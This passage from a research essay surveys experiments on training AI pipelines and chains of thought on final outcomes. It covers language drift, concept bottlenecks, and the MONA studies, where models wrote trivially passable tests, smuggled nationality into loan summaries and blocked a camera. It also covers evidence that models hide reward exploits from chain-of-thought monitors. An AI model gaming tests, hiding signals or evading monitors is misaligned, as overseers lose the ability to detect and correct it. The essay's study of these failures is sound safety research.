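The kind of penalty matters as well as its strength. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) added a reward for fluency, measured by the probability a language model assigns to the text. This reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve meaning, so they also added a constraint on meaning. A fluency reward wouldn't help with the reporter, since "trustworthy" is fluent whether or not it is true.

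Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift from human language limits the reward a model can reach, but this doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable lowers that reward. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model also drifts when it stops making human mistakes. A model that always answered correctly, and reasoned exactly as people do when they get the answer right, would have infinite drift.

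There is also some evidence that limiting drift can help performance. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied a model, trained the copy on task success and had the original imitate the copy's outputs. This reduced drift and improved task completion compared with their baselines in a toy signalling game and a translation game.

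Using one component for several tasks can also reduce drift. Jacob and colleagues added a second version of their button game, in which a triangle calls for blue and a square for red, with its own instructor but the same executor. If the two instructors start out alike, their early mistakes push the executor in opposite directions and cancel out. The executor then keeps its original understanding of the words as long as it starts out obeying more than half the time, and each instructor learns to use the words as the executor understands them. Jacob and colleagues prove this only for agents with one parameter each. Training neural networks on several versions of a strategy game reduced drift but did not eliminate it.

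### When the role was wrong to begin with

Some departures from a role are improvements. Suppose the developers told the reporter to call every trial with fewer than 100 participants untrustworthy, and the 15 "untrustworthy" studies whose claims the expert accepts are careful small trials. A reporter that learns to call them trustworthy breaks the written rule but describes the studies more accurately. Process-based training against that rule would have preserved the mistake, because reviewers who apply the rule correctly would mark the better labels wrong.

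The final score is 100 whether the 15 studies are careful small trials or poor ones from famous journals, so someone has to read them to tell which they are. If they are careful trials, the developers can correct the definition and resume grading each label separately. If they are poor ones, the developers can give the label more weight or rename the field "expert likely to accept". Renaming would make all 100 labels accurate, but no component of the pipeline would then report whether a study is trustworthy.

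Ought's researchers used the first of these routes when they repaired their placebo pipeline by hand. The final result therefore affected the pipeline only through changes made by people who could explain what the new step was for.

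## Experiments on pipelines trained on the final result

To test premise 4, researchers need a pipeline whose intermediate output has a checkable intended meaning, such as an English sentence that should translate a French one. They train the pipeline on its final result, then measure the final score and how well the intermediate output still matches its intended meaning. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2021 with networks that were tiny by current standards. The MONA experiments of 2025 are closer to current pipelines, because two of the three used a language model.

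### Translating French to German through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela connected two translation networks that had already been trained on other texts. The first translated French photo captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. The researchers then trained the two networks together on about 30,000 captions. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, so the reward included no measure of the English's quality.

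They scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of a reference translation. A falling English score means the messages have moved away from what a person would have written.

| What the researchers trained | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| The German translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
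| Both, on the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the photo | 26.2 | 27.9 |

Training both networks on the German alone cut the English score by more than half. For a photo of an old man in a black jacket, the English ended in "table table table table table table" and never mentioned a man. The German translator still produced a sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at a table.

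One of the trained pairs began to use "punk" for "child". In 35 captions where the reference English had "child", the network wrote "punk" 15 times, though nothing in its training data linked the two words. This is a small version of the swapped meanings that Jacob and colleagues analysed, and it happened even though the networks already knew English. Large language models know English far better, so the same swap is less likely in a current pipeline.

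Training both networks, which let the English drift, raised the German score by 8.2 points, only 2.1 more than training the German translator alone, which left the English untouched. Adding the two extra rewards kept the English close to its original quality and produced better German than either simpler method. The fluency figures in the table come from a language model trained on image captions. One trained on Wikipedia text restored the English score only to 21.6, so the constraint worked best when the language model was trained on the same kind of text as the messages.

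### Questions rewritten for a machine reader

A pipeline can drift even when the component that reads the messages never changes. In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) put a question rewriter in front of a question-answering network with frozen weights. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the network drew its answers from search results. The rewriter first learned to paraphrase English, and was then rewarded with the F1 score of the network's answer, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

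| Question given to the answering network | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|
| The original clue | 34.6 |
| The rewriter's paraphrase, before training on answers | 31.0 |
| The rewriter's question, after training on answers | 36.8 |

During the same training, the rewriter's BLEU score on a separate paraphrasing test fell from 11.4 to 8.6. It rewrote a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi as "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Of the rewriter's top questions, 99.8% began with "What is name", a phrase that never appeared in the original clues. Buck and colleagues suspect the phrase helped because nearly every answer was a name.

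The rewriter's outputs were poor paraphrases of the original questions, but Buck and colleagues could explain much of what it did. It repeated informative words and tended to use singular forms instead of plurals, both old search-engine techniques. Other changes made sense only for this particular answering network, such as turning "dense" into the non-word "densey", which the network could still use because it processed words letter by letter. The outputs could therefore still be studied, but reading them as questions would be misleading.

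Developers who train only an orchestrator and freeze its subagents do something similar. The result suggests that the orchestrator may learn to write requests that suit the subagents' quirks better than they suit a human reader.

### Modules that take over each other's work

A neural module network consists of small networks, each with a named job, and a program sets the order in which they run. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds the dogs, picks out the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts, so it reads like an explanation of the answer.

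Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether each module in a network did the step it was assigned. They supplied correct programs and trained the modules mainly on whether the final answer was right. For 536 examples, experts marked the parts of the picture that each module should have picked out. The researchers scored agreement between the modules and the experts from 0 to 1, though the image regions the modules could choose from limited the highest possible score to 0.89.

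| Version | Correct answers | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting module can see the picture | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module only adds up the probabilities it receives | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting module can also discount overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, with finding and filtering taught in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| As above, with words meant for other modules hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

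In the most accurate version, the counting module had enough capacity to do the finding and filtering itself, so training on the answer did little to make the other modules perform those steps. In one example, the finding module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the picture, and the counting module still reported the correct number, three. A network without modules scored 71.7%, so this version matched the accuracy of an opaque network but added a misleading explanation.

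Modules also did work meant for other modules because their input contained too much information about the question. A module meant to find llamas found none, apparently because its input indicated that the sentence was about llamas eating, and no llamas in the picture were eating. Removing the information about the other words fixed this. The most faithful version lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and its agreement of 0.47 was only about half the maximum.

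Worry about hidden knowledge is one reason to keep components small. These results add a more ordinary reason, because they show that a component with spare capacity can take over its neighbours' roles. A large language model has plenty of spare capacity in every call. If the component that synthesizes the iron-supplement review can recall what doctors say about iron, end-to-end training may teach it to do so, and the judging calls may then contribute little.

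The researchers also built a version that answers questions about written passages. Supervising some of the modules' outputs cut a measure of their error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Supervision also improved generalization to new kinds of question. After training on questions that needed a maximum or "greater than", the network scored 78.3 on questions that needed a minimum or "less than", compared with 32.3 without supervision. Subramanian and colleagues found no such improvement in generalization with pictures, where the least faithful version tended to generalize best.

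### X-rays, birds and concepts that carry too much

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One, $g$, reads an image $x$ and predicts human-defined concepts such as "bone spurs". The other, $f$, sees only those predictions and gives the final answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train this small pipeline:

- Independent training teaches $g$ to match the true concepts, and teaches $f$ to predict the answer from the true concepts.
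- Sequential training teaches $g$ in the same way, then teaches $f$ from the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to lower a combined error.

The combined error for one image, with true answer $y$ and true concepts $c_j$, is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the error in concept $j$. The weight $\lambda$ does what the weight on the local check did in the reporter example. At $\lambda=0$ nothing holds the concepts in place, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches sequential training. In both independent and sequential training, $g$ never receives a signal from the final answer, so its training is process-based.

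The researchers tested this on about 36,000 knee X-rays, with ten concepts used to grade arthritis, and on about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Training | Knee severity error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
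| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Final answer only | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept errors in the bottom row come from a simple probe that the researchers fitted afterwards to recover the concepts from the network's internal activity.

Joint training made the bird model clearly better at naming species and left its attribute predictions as accurate as before. Together with the supervised text modules, this is some of the best evidence that a pipeline can learn from its final score and keep its intermediate outputs accurate. The bird model did so only because every image came with correct attribute labels and the joint error included mistakes on them. The researchers also chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best final accuracy among models that kept accurate attributes.

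A model can predict concepts accurately without $f$ using them as a person would. Koh and colleagues tested for this by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, as a radiologist might when correcting the model. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts made the jointly trained model slightly worse, so $f$ depended on something in the predictions other than their stated meaning. On the birds, correcting the attributes didn't help the joint model until the researchers changed how it passed the attributes to $f$, and that change raised its species error to 22.4%.

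$f$ can depend on information hidden in the concept scores. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for this by training models to predict the severity of knee arthritis with a single concept in the bottleneck. The benchmark was a model given that concept's true value, since a score that encoded only the concept could carry no more information. Models trained independently or in sequence did about as well as the benchmark. The jointly trained models did far better, which means their single "concept" also carried other information about severity.

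Sequential training removes the incentive to hide information, but the first part's outputs can still carry more than they are meant to. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), the concept predictor learned only from concept labels. A second network using its outputs still got 95.9% of the final labels right, compared with about 60% for always guessing the more common label. Some of this came from the concepts themselves, which also predicted the label better than guessing. But a raw score such as 0.83 contains more information than a yes or no, and a second part trained on the final answer can use the extra detail.

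Independent training avoids this while $f$ is learning, because $f$ only sees true concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes it as the method that keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but loses some performance because $f$ later has to work from imperfect predictions. For the iron review, a simpler protection is to let the judging calls pass on only "yes" or "no". These judgments can still be false, but they can't include a hint about which answer the user wants.

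*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) applied the bottleneck idea to teams of agents in a simulated kitchen. The agents had to pass their decisions through concepts a person could read. Agents trained jointly earned about as much reward as agents whose concept predictors had no access to the reward signal. The paper interprets this as a reassuring sign that joint training wasn't "hacking" the concepts. The similar rewards do suggest that the agents gained nothing from hacking. But a component can also drift without any gain, as the two mislabelled judgements in the iron review showed, so comparing rewards can't replace checking the concepts.

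### Tests written to be easy to pass

The MONA experiments compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, which credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten test cases for a short programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. Another language model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues kept a separate set of good tests to measure whether the programs worked.

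After 300 to 400 training steps, both models wrote reasonable code. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote narrower tests, however. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary model's tests were trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. That program passed all ten tests and was eight characters shorter than a correct one, which earned it an extra 0.016 in reward, at 0.002 per character. Later, the model settled on writing ten copies of one test and a program that returned a fixed value.

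Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary model got a higher reward in training than the MONA model but did worse on the separate tests. The researchers confirmed that both models had tried the trick of writing easy tests. Under MONA, an easy test did not raise the reward for the test-writing step, because that reward did not include the program's score.

The marker did not penalize the repeated tests because none of them was wrong. In the reporter example's terms, the local check caught none of the drift ($p=0$). Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewarded drift for its effect on the final score. MONA rewarded varied and repeated tests equally, so the tests stayed about as varied as the model already tended to make them. If the model had started out writing ten copies of one test, the marks would not have corrected this.

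Reading the tests would have exposed this hack straight away, so the pipeline was still inspectable. It was no longer bounded, because the test-writing step had learned to influence how the next step would be judged. MONA does not prevent a hack within a single step, in which the program recognizes the inputs in the tests and returns the expected output for each. Farquhar and colleagues regard such hacks as usually easier to detect.

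The researchers suspect that the "bad programmer" instruction subtly affected what the model explored. It probably doesn't explain the hack, because ordinary reinforcement learning also produced the hack without the instruction. But without it, the MONA model would have learned nothing new. The results therefore show that MONA avoided a particular hack while a deliberately weakened model recovered, but they are weaker evidence about whether MONA can improve a strong model beyond its starting ability.

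### Loan decisions that depended on nationality

In the loan task, the same kind of model decided on each application using only its own summary. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash penalized any direct or indirect mention of nationality in the summary.

The researchers generated the applications so that nationality would be tempting. They marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" English. Because a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, the best possible average without nationality, from deciding by cash flow alone, was

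$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

In five runs of each method, the MONA model reached roughly this limit and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. Both had penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities, as described earlier, the MONA model's score stayed the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply because its summaries still contained information about nationality.

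Of the MONA experiments, this one most clearly shows a pipeline that stops being inspectable. Each of the ordinary model's summaries looked acceptable on its own. To find the problem, the researchers had to suspect that nationality mattered and run the whole pipeline on altered applications. A developer who didn't know which fact to alter would have had only an unusually high score as a warning, and in most real tasks nobody knows the highest score that can be reached honestly, which here was 0.4.

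One experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide things. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and nationality still reached the decision through the summaries. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training, and that this shaped what it explored. In this task, the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal, as premise 4 predicts, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training against a monitor makes a model more secretive.

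The earlier finding that the two steps came to coordinate only late in training comes from a test in which the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen, untrained copy of the model. The copy at first decided nearly as well as the trained model but later fell behind. A developer who tests each summary on a separate model could therefore miss the later stage of the drift.

The hack also returned under myopic training when the frozen copy's decisions served as the approval for the summaries, but not when the approval came from a language model that read each summary and judged it directly.

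Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and one model did both, so the steps could coordinate more easily than in a pipeline of separately trained models. The researchers also created a strong incentive to use the forbidden clue, nationality, by making it a perfect predictor. The experiments show that training on a final score can change what a summary conveys while the summary still passes a check. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, where the forbidden clue is usually weak or absent.

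### Blocking the camera

The third MONA setting is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It has no messages to read, but it shows how far ahead an agent must be trained to look before a multi-step hack earns more than the intended behavior. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

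Because the grid is tiny, the researchers could calculate the best behaviour for any planning horizon, from one move up to the full 50-move game. For approval, they worked out the value of each position to an agent that behaves as intended, then added random noise to imitate a fallible overseer.

With accurate approval and a one-move horizon (MONA), the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking. In this experiment, an agent with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but with a short horizon it hacked less than an agent trained with very noisy approval.

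To test whether MONA avoids the hack only because the agent never finds it, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. In all three attempts, the network stopped blocking the camera and pushed in a single box, after about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. However, the approval was near-ideal because it came from an exact solution of the game as its designers meant it to be played. The overseer of a real project has no such solution, and errors in a person's approval are unlikely to be random. People tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them.

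## Does written reasoning stay readable under outcome training?

Most current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. This resembles a pipeline inside one model call, since later sentences build on earlier ones. But developers rarely grade the sentences separately. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the published training recipes for two Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers and the right output format without checking the reasoning's content, and Kimi K1.5's developers judged reasoning largely by whether it led to a correct answer.

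Training on answers still changes the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, used a common method in which the model makes $G$ attempts at a question $q$. Attempt $z_i$ is the reasoning followed by the answer, and $R_i$ is the reward for the answer alone. On average, the weights move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid z_{i,<t},q),\qquad A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

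where $z_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th word fragment of the attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so every word of the two successful attempts, reasoning included, gets a push of 0.75 towards being more likely. Every word of the other six gets a push of 0.25 the other way. The reasoning is in the same position as the first component's message in the two-part pipeline analysed earlier, which became more likely because of what followed it, whether or not it was true.

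Researchers measure the effect on reasoning in several ways. Reasoning is legible if a person or a weaker model can follow it. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so fluent reasoning can still be unfaithful. It is monitorable if it helps a reader, usually another model called a monitor, tell what the model is doing.

### Subquestions answered in separate contexts

Factored cognition once looked like a way to make reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried three ways of prompting one Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasoned freely. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that contained neither the original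 question nor the other subquestions, then combined the answers.

To test whether the model used its reasoning, the researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer, to test whether something outside the stated reasoning influenced the model's answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
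|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The model never mentioned the user's suggestion in its reasoning, so a reader would not have known why it chose the wrong answer. The calls that answered subquestions ran in separate contexts and did not see the suggestion. It could still affect the call that wrote the subquestions and the call that combined the answers, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points.

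Splitting lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with free reasoning. An answer that depends more on each step is also more likely to be wrong when the model makes a genuine error in one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their result describes a decomposed pipeline before any training on its final answers.

### Solutions that people could no longer check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

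The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Before the training, the contractors could do this reliably for the model's solutions. Afterward they were slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful. The loss would probably be smaller for readers with more time.

To keep solutions checkable, the researchers built a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training for the next round, so that it learned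 to catch subtler errors.

After several rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original model. It was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

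The prover's reward combines a final score with a local check, in the terms used earlier for the reporter. The sneaky role exists to improve the check. The verifier also learned from known correct answers, which a reviewer of open-ended work would not have.

### How much legibility does outcome training cost?

Later models show the same problem in less controlled settings. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning became less readable and switched between languages unprompted. It also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, planned its moves in some puzzle games using an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

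Their own experiment found a smaller effect. They trained a small Qwen model on the final answers to competition maths problems, then had it take turns with a frozen copy of the original model, each writing one step of a solution. The pair kept 94.3% of the trained model's solo score, counting a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right.

Jiao and colleagues recovered most of the loss without grading the reasoning. During training, a coin toss at every word decided whether the trained model or the frozen copy wrote next. The pair earned one reward for the final answer, and only the trained model's words counted in its update. If the trained model wrote in a way the copy couldn't continue, the pair failed more often. The resulting model was about as accurate alone as the ordinary one and kept 99.8% of its score when it shared the work. But the copy may succeed by correcting errors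 or reasoning independently, so a successful handover doesn't prove that it understood the trained model's reasoning. No people read the solutions in these tests.

Outcome training can also make reasoning more informative, at least for a while. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) trained two small models on different mixtures of problems, then added hints to test questions and used a monitor to judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the fraction of hint-influenced answers that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the fraction of uninfluenced answers that it passed. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flags half the answers at random scores 0.25.

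Training on maths raised this score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. Training on science raised it by 0.06, then produced no further gain. The score improved most when the training data included instructions with several constraints. The early figures include some luck because they come from the best result in the first 300 steps, but quick gains that then stall also appear in earlier studies. Models that got better at the tasks did not reliably become more monitorable.

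### Reasoning that describes the question instead of the reward

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when the reward is wrong. They trained three openly available models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. A control version of each model received a correct reward, and another received a reward that favoured something the prompt hadn't asked for. Both rewards depended only on the output. The table gives the range across the three models, using the same kind of monitor score as before.

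| What the prompt asked for | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs that exploited the flaw | Monitor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Fair scores for two responses that people liked equally | A higher score for the response from a Gemini model | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| A program that passes all the tests | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

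When a model exploited the flaw, the monitor flagged it only 18% of the time on average. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. Training had not penalised them for anything they admitted in their reasoning. The prompt mentioned the limit but not the reward, and the models' reasoning was mostly about the prompt.

This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Xiong and colleagues trace their gains partly to models attending more to the prompt, which helps a monitor detect the influence of a hint in that prompt but not the influence of a habit learned in training.

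Yan and Hewitt's rewards are more perverse than most real mistakes, since two of the three directly contradict the request. Writing a longer answer also takes no planning, and Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reasoning is easier to monitor when the task requires several steps of computation. A hack that needs a plan might therefore show up more clearly in the reasoning. Still, the experiment establishes that leaving the reasoning ungraded isn't enough to keep it informative.

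The researchers made the reasoning easier to monitor by changing the prompt, without needing to know in advance what was wrong with the reward. They collected outputs with high and low rewards, had a language model guess what the reward favoured, and kept the guess that most helped an untrained model score well. They then continued training with that guess in the prompt. The models began to mention the reward's flaw in their reasoning, and the monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the measure.

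Misleading reasoning can also arise without outcome training. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on valid worked solutions to artificial maths problems, where a program could check each step. On familiar problems, correct answers nearly always came with valid steps. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid steps. In more than half of those solutions, the arithmetic was correct and the only error was combining the wrong quantities. A developer who selects transcripts for reaching the right answer would keep these flawed solutions.

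### Two pieces of advice that seem to clash

Process-based training requires developers to grade the steps, and OpenAI has argued for labelling the steps of maths solutions. In 2025, however, OpenAI warned that strongly and directly supervising the chain of thought can teach models to hide their intentions while still misbehaving.

The formula for mixing a local check with a final score shows where the danger comes from. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in the final reward, and a grader reads the reasoning but can't see the flaw in the output. The reasoning grade has weight $w$ and the final reward has weight $1-w$, and each is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

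| What the model does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Does the task properly, with good-looking reasoning | $w$ |
| Exploits the flaw, with reasoning that reveals it | $1-w$ |
| Exploits the flaw, with good-looking reasoning | $1$ |

For any $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, the last row earns the most. When the reasoning isn't graded ($w=0$), the last two rows tie. Training still rewards the exploit but gives the model no reason to stop mentioning it, so the monitor might catch it. When there is no final reward ($w=1$), the first and last rows tie, and training doesn't favour the exploit.

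The two pieces of advice therefore conflict most when developers reward the final result and also grade the thinking that led to it. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 study that similarly found that reasoning can become obscure when the reward for it conflicts with the reward for the output. Purely process-based training avoids this conflict but has a milder one, because a model judged on its reasoning may learn to write what reviewers like while reaching the answer in some other way.

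Some researchers want to grade the reasoning anyway. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests rewards that balance correctness with legibility, since legibility is now mostly a by-product of training for other things. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) combines a reward for the outcome with a reward from a model that reads the reasoning. It tests the result with three monitors not used in training. This is a sensible precaution, because a model might learn to score well only with the model that grades its reasoning.

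### Grading the output and leaving the thinking alone

A factored pipeline can follow both pieces of advice by grading a step's output but not the reasoning that led to it. In the iron-supplement review, for example, the component that decides whether a trial was randomised may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it answers "yes". The reviewer grades only the "yes" and never sees the reasoning.

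Suppose the component had guessed from the journal's fame. If the reviewer also marked the thinking and objected to guesses, the component could keep guessing and leave the journal out of its thinking. If she marks only the answer, wrong guesses lose reward, and the thinking may still show other readers that the component guessed. Developers can have a monitor read the thinking and raise an alarm, provided the alarm doesn't feed into the reward. If they respond to each alarm by retraining until the alarms stop, they apply much the same pressure as a grader, but more slowly.

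Grading only the output works well when the overseer can check it without help. It works less well for a plan or a proposed action, because the overseer usually needs to know the reasons before approving it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's chain of thought from its proof of correctness. The component could think freely, then write an explanation for the overseer, who grades it as part of the output. The explanation may leave out the real reasons for the proposal, but someone else might notice this by reading the ungraded thinking.

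The separation can protect the thinking only to a limited extent, because the same weights produce both texts and habits that graders reward in the output could spread to the thinking. If the reviewer's marks are systematically wrong, Yan and Hewitt's result suggests that the component will learn to exploit the error without revealing this in its thinking. Correct local marks therefore matter more than a rule about which text to grade, and small subtasks make them easier to give. But the loan experiment showed that a summary can pass a local check and still carry a forbidden signal.

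### Developers' positions in autumn 2026

OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning, but has sometimes done so by accident. In these incidents, language models read transcripts and gave scores that fed into the reward. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported no clear loss of monitorability as a result. OpenAI still expected that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability, and kept its policy of avoiding such grading. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic had also graded reasoning by accident when it trained Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

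Monitorability has fallen even without direct grading of written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its tests. The company still calls monitorable reasoning a core goal of its research, but says the results reinforce the need for auditing methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

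The Astra findings don't identify the cause, and outcome training is only one possible contributor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists several reasons to expect a decline, including length penalties that compress the reasoning, accidental pressure from other stages of training, and larger models needing to write down less of their reasoning.

New designs could also reduce how much reasoning appears as text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable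 reasoning.

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, challenged the view that developers can only protect monitorability by leaving the reasoning alone. They added a training stage that raises the mutual information between the reasoning $c$ and the output $o$, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other:

$$I(C;O)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(o\mid c)}{p(o)}\right]$$

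The mutual information between the reasoning and the output is zero if the reasoning gives no information about the output. In three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, the extra stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour. The objective needs no labels and no grader to judge how good the reasoning looks, so it removes the most obvious incentive to write for a grader. But mutual information can be high even when the text doesn't mean what a person would take it to mean. The reporter that signalled its answer with "only" and "just" would score as highly as one that stated the answer openly. Developers who use this method therefore still need readers or monitors to check that the reasoning makes sense.

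## Which kind of training performs better

Developers would have an easy choice if the training that keeps a pipeline readable also performed better. Researchers have compared process-based and outcome-based training mostly on mathematics, where a person can check the working and a program can check the answer. In nearly all of these experiments, a single model wrote the whole solution, so the results are only indirect evidence about pipelines.

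### Right answers and sound working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison. It used grade-school word problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. It reported final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the model's solution.

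Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions. Their most outcome-based method started from five worked examples, had the model write many solutions, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model picked among them.

| Training | What picked the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
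|---|---|---|---|
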